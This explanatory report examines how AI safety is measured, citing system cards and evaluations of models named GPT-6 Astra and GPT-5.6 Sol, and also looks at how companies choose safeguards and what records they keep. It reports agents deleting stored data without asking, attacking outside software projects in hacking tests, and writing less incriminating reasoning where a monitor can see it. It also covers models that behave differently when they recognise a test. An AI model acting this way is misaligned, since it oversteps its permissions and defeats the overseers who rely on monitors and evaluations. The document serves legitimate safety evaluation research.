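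Counting lesser incidents helps somewhat. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own past work and simulated how its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol would handle the next step. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, for actions such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be luck.

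Neither model received a flag at level 4, the most serious level, which covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan. But when something happens zero times in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 18,000. If agents carried out a million such tasks a day, there could be up to 55 level 4 incidents daily.

The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor could detect less. When there are no events to count, forecasters can use a forecasting model, as they did to estimate that a six-week training delay would gain two or three days, but the result depends on their assumptions.

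Companies also choose much of the evidence that outsiders see. A developer knows which of its safeguards are weak and can stay silent about them, and outsiders can't distinguish that silence from ordinary discretion about security. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each part of a commitment, for example six months after making it, and especially what they would not have done otherwise. Few current disclosures try to identify those additional actions.

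Any published score gives companies a reason to focus on raising it. The Future of Life Institute says it wants its Index to create reputational pressure. Such pressure can improve safety, but it can also reward paperwork. Under the White House scoring, a company that published a convincing description of a programme against insider threats would gain 3.3 percentage points whether or not the programme worked. Scores from model tests have a similar weakness, since results on some safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability.

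A grader could gather evidence about motive by announcing a new indicator to half the companies, chosen at random, and telling the rest a year later. If the first half did more of the listed work than the rest, and less of some equally useful unlisted work, the grade would be the likely cause. Nine companies are too few for a firm answer, but repeating this with many indicators would gradually add evidence.

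### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. When Astra was set to reason at great length, its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, this rose to 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, both because of these mentions and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

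A model can score better on safety tests without becoming safer in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, it will misbehave in 5% of tests. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 1%. The developer could honestly report a fivefold improvement in safety, though nothing had changed for users.

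A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger.

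A November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), provides better evidence of this reversed bias. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 23% when they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

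Replaying real work partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Excluding every task in which either model voiced suspicion hardly changed the comparison, and Astra still got about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But models may also notice a test without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

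### Records a company would need to keep

Outsiders usually see only the measure that a company chose, whereas the effectiveness gap depends on the best one it turned down. A company that wanted to know whether reputation was distorting its choices would need to write down, before each important decision:

- every serious option, including the rejected ones, with its cost in money, staff time, computing power and delay
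- how much harm each option should prevent, with a range and the name of whoever made the estimate
- who would learn of the choice, and whether anyone responsible for publicity took part in making it
- the reasons for the choice and any objections

Afterwards it would need to add what happened, including near misses and the burden on users, such as harmless requests that a filter blocked.

If the safety lead had recorded estimates for both the filter and the security work, the gap would be obvious, but a single case could have many explanations. If a company's teams repeatedly passed over the option with the higher estimate when outsiders would see the choice, and rarely did so otherwise, reputation would be a much more likely explanation. The company could then test that explanation by tossing a coin to decide whether to announce each minor choice immediately or a year later, excluding anything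 the law requires it to disclose.

The estimates are the weak point because a lead who stands to gain from the filter may sincerely overrate it, and then the record will contain no gap. Someone who neither makes the choice nor benefits from it should therefore make the estimates, and the company should check past estimates against results. It can do that much sooner for blocked jailbreaks or repaired security flaws than for catastrophes.

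Companies have a strong reason not to keep records of the safeguards they reject. After a disaster, a document showing that managers had turned down a more effective safeguard would be very damaging in court, even if their decision was sensible given what they knew. Fear of blame could discourage companies from keeping the records that would show how that fear affects their choices. Giving the records to embedded evaluators in confidence might reduce that risk. But Anthropic can ask METR to leave legally privileged material out of its reports, so a company that wanted to keep its rejected options from the public could try having its lawyers handle them.
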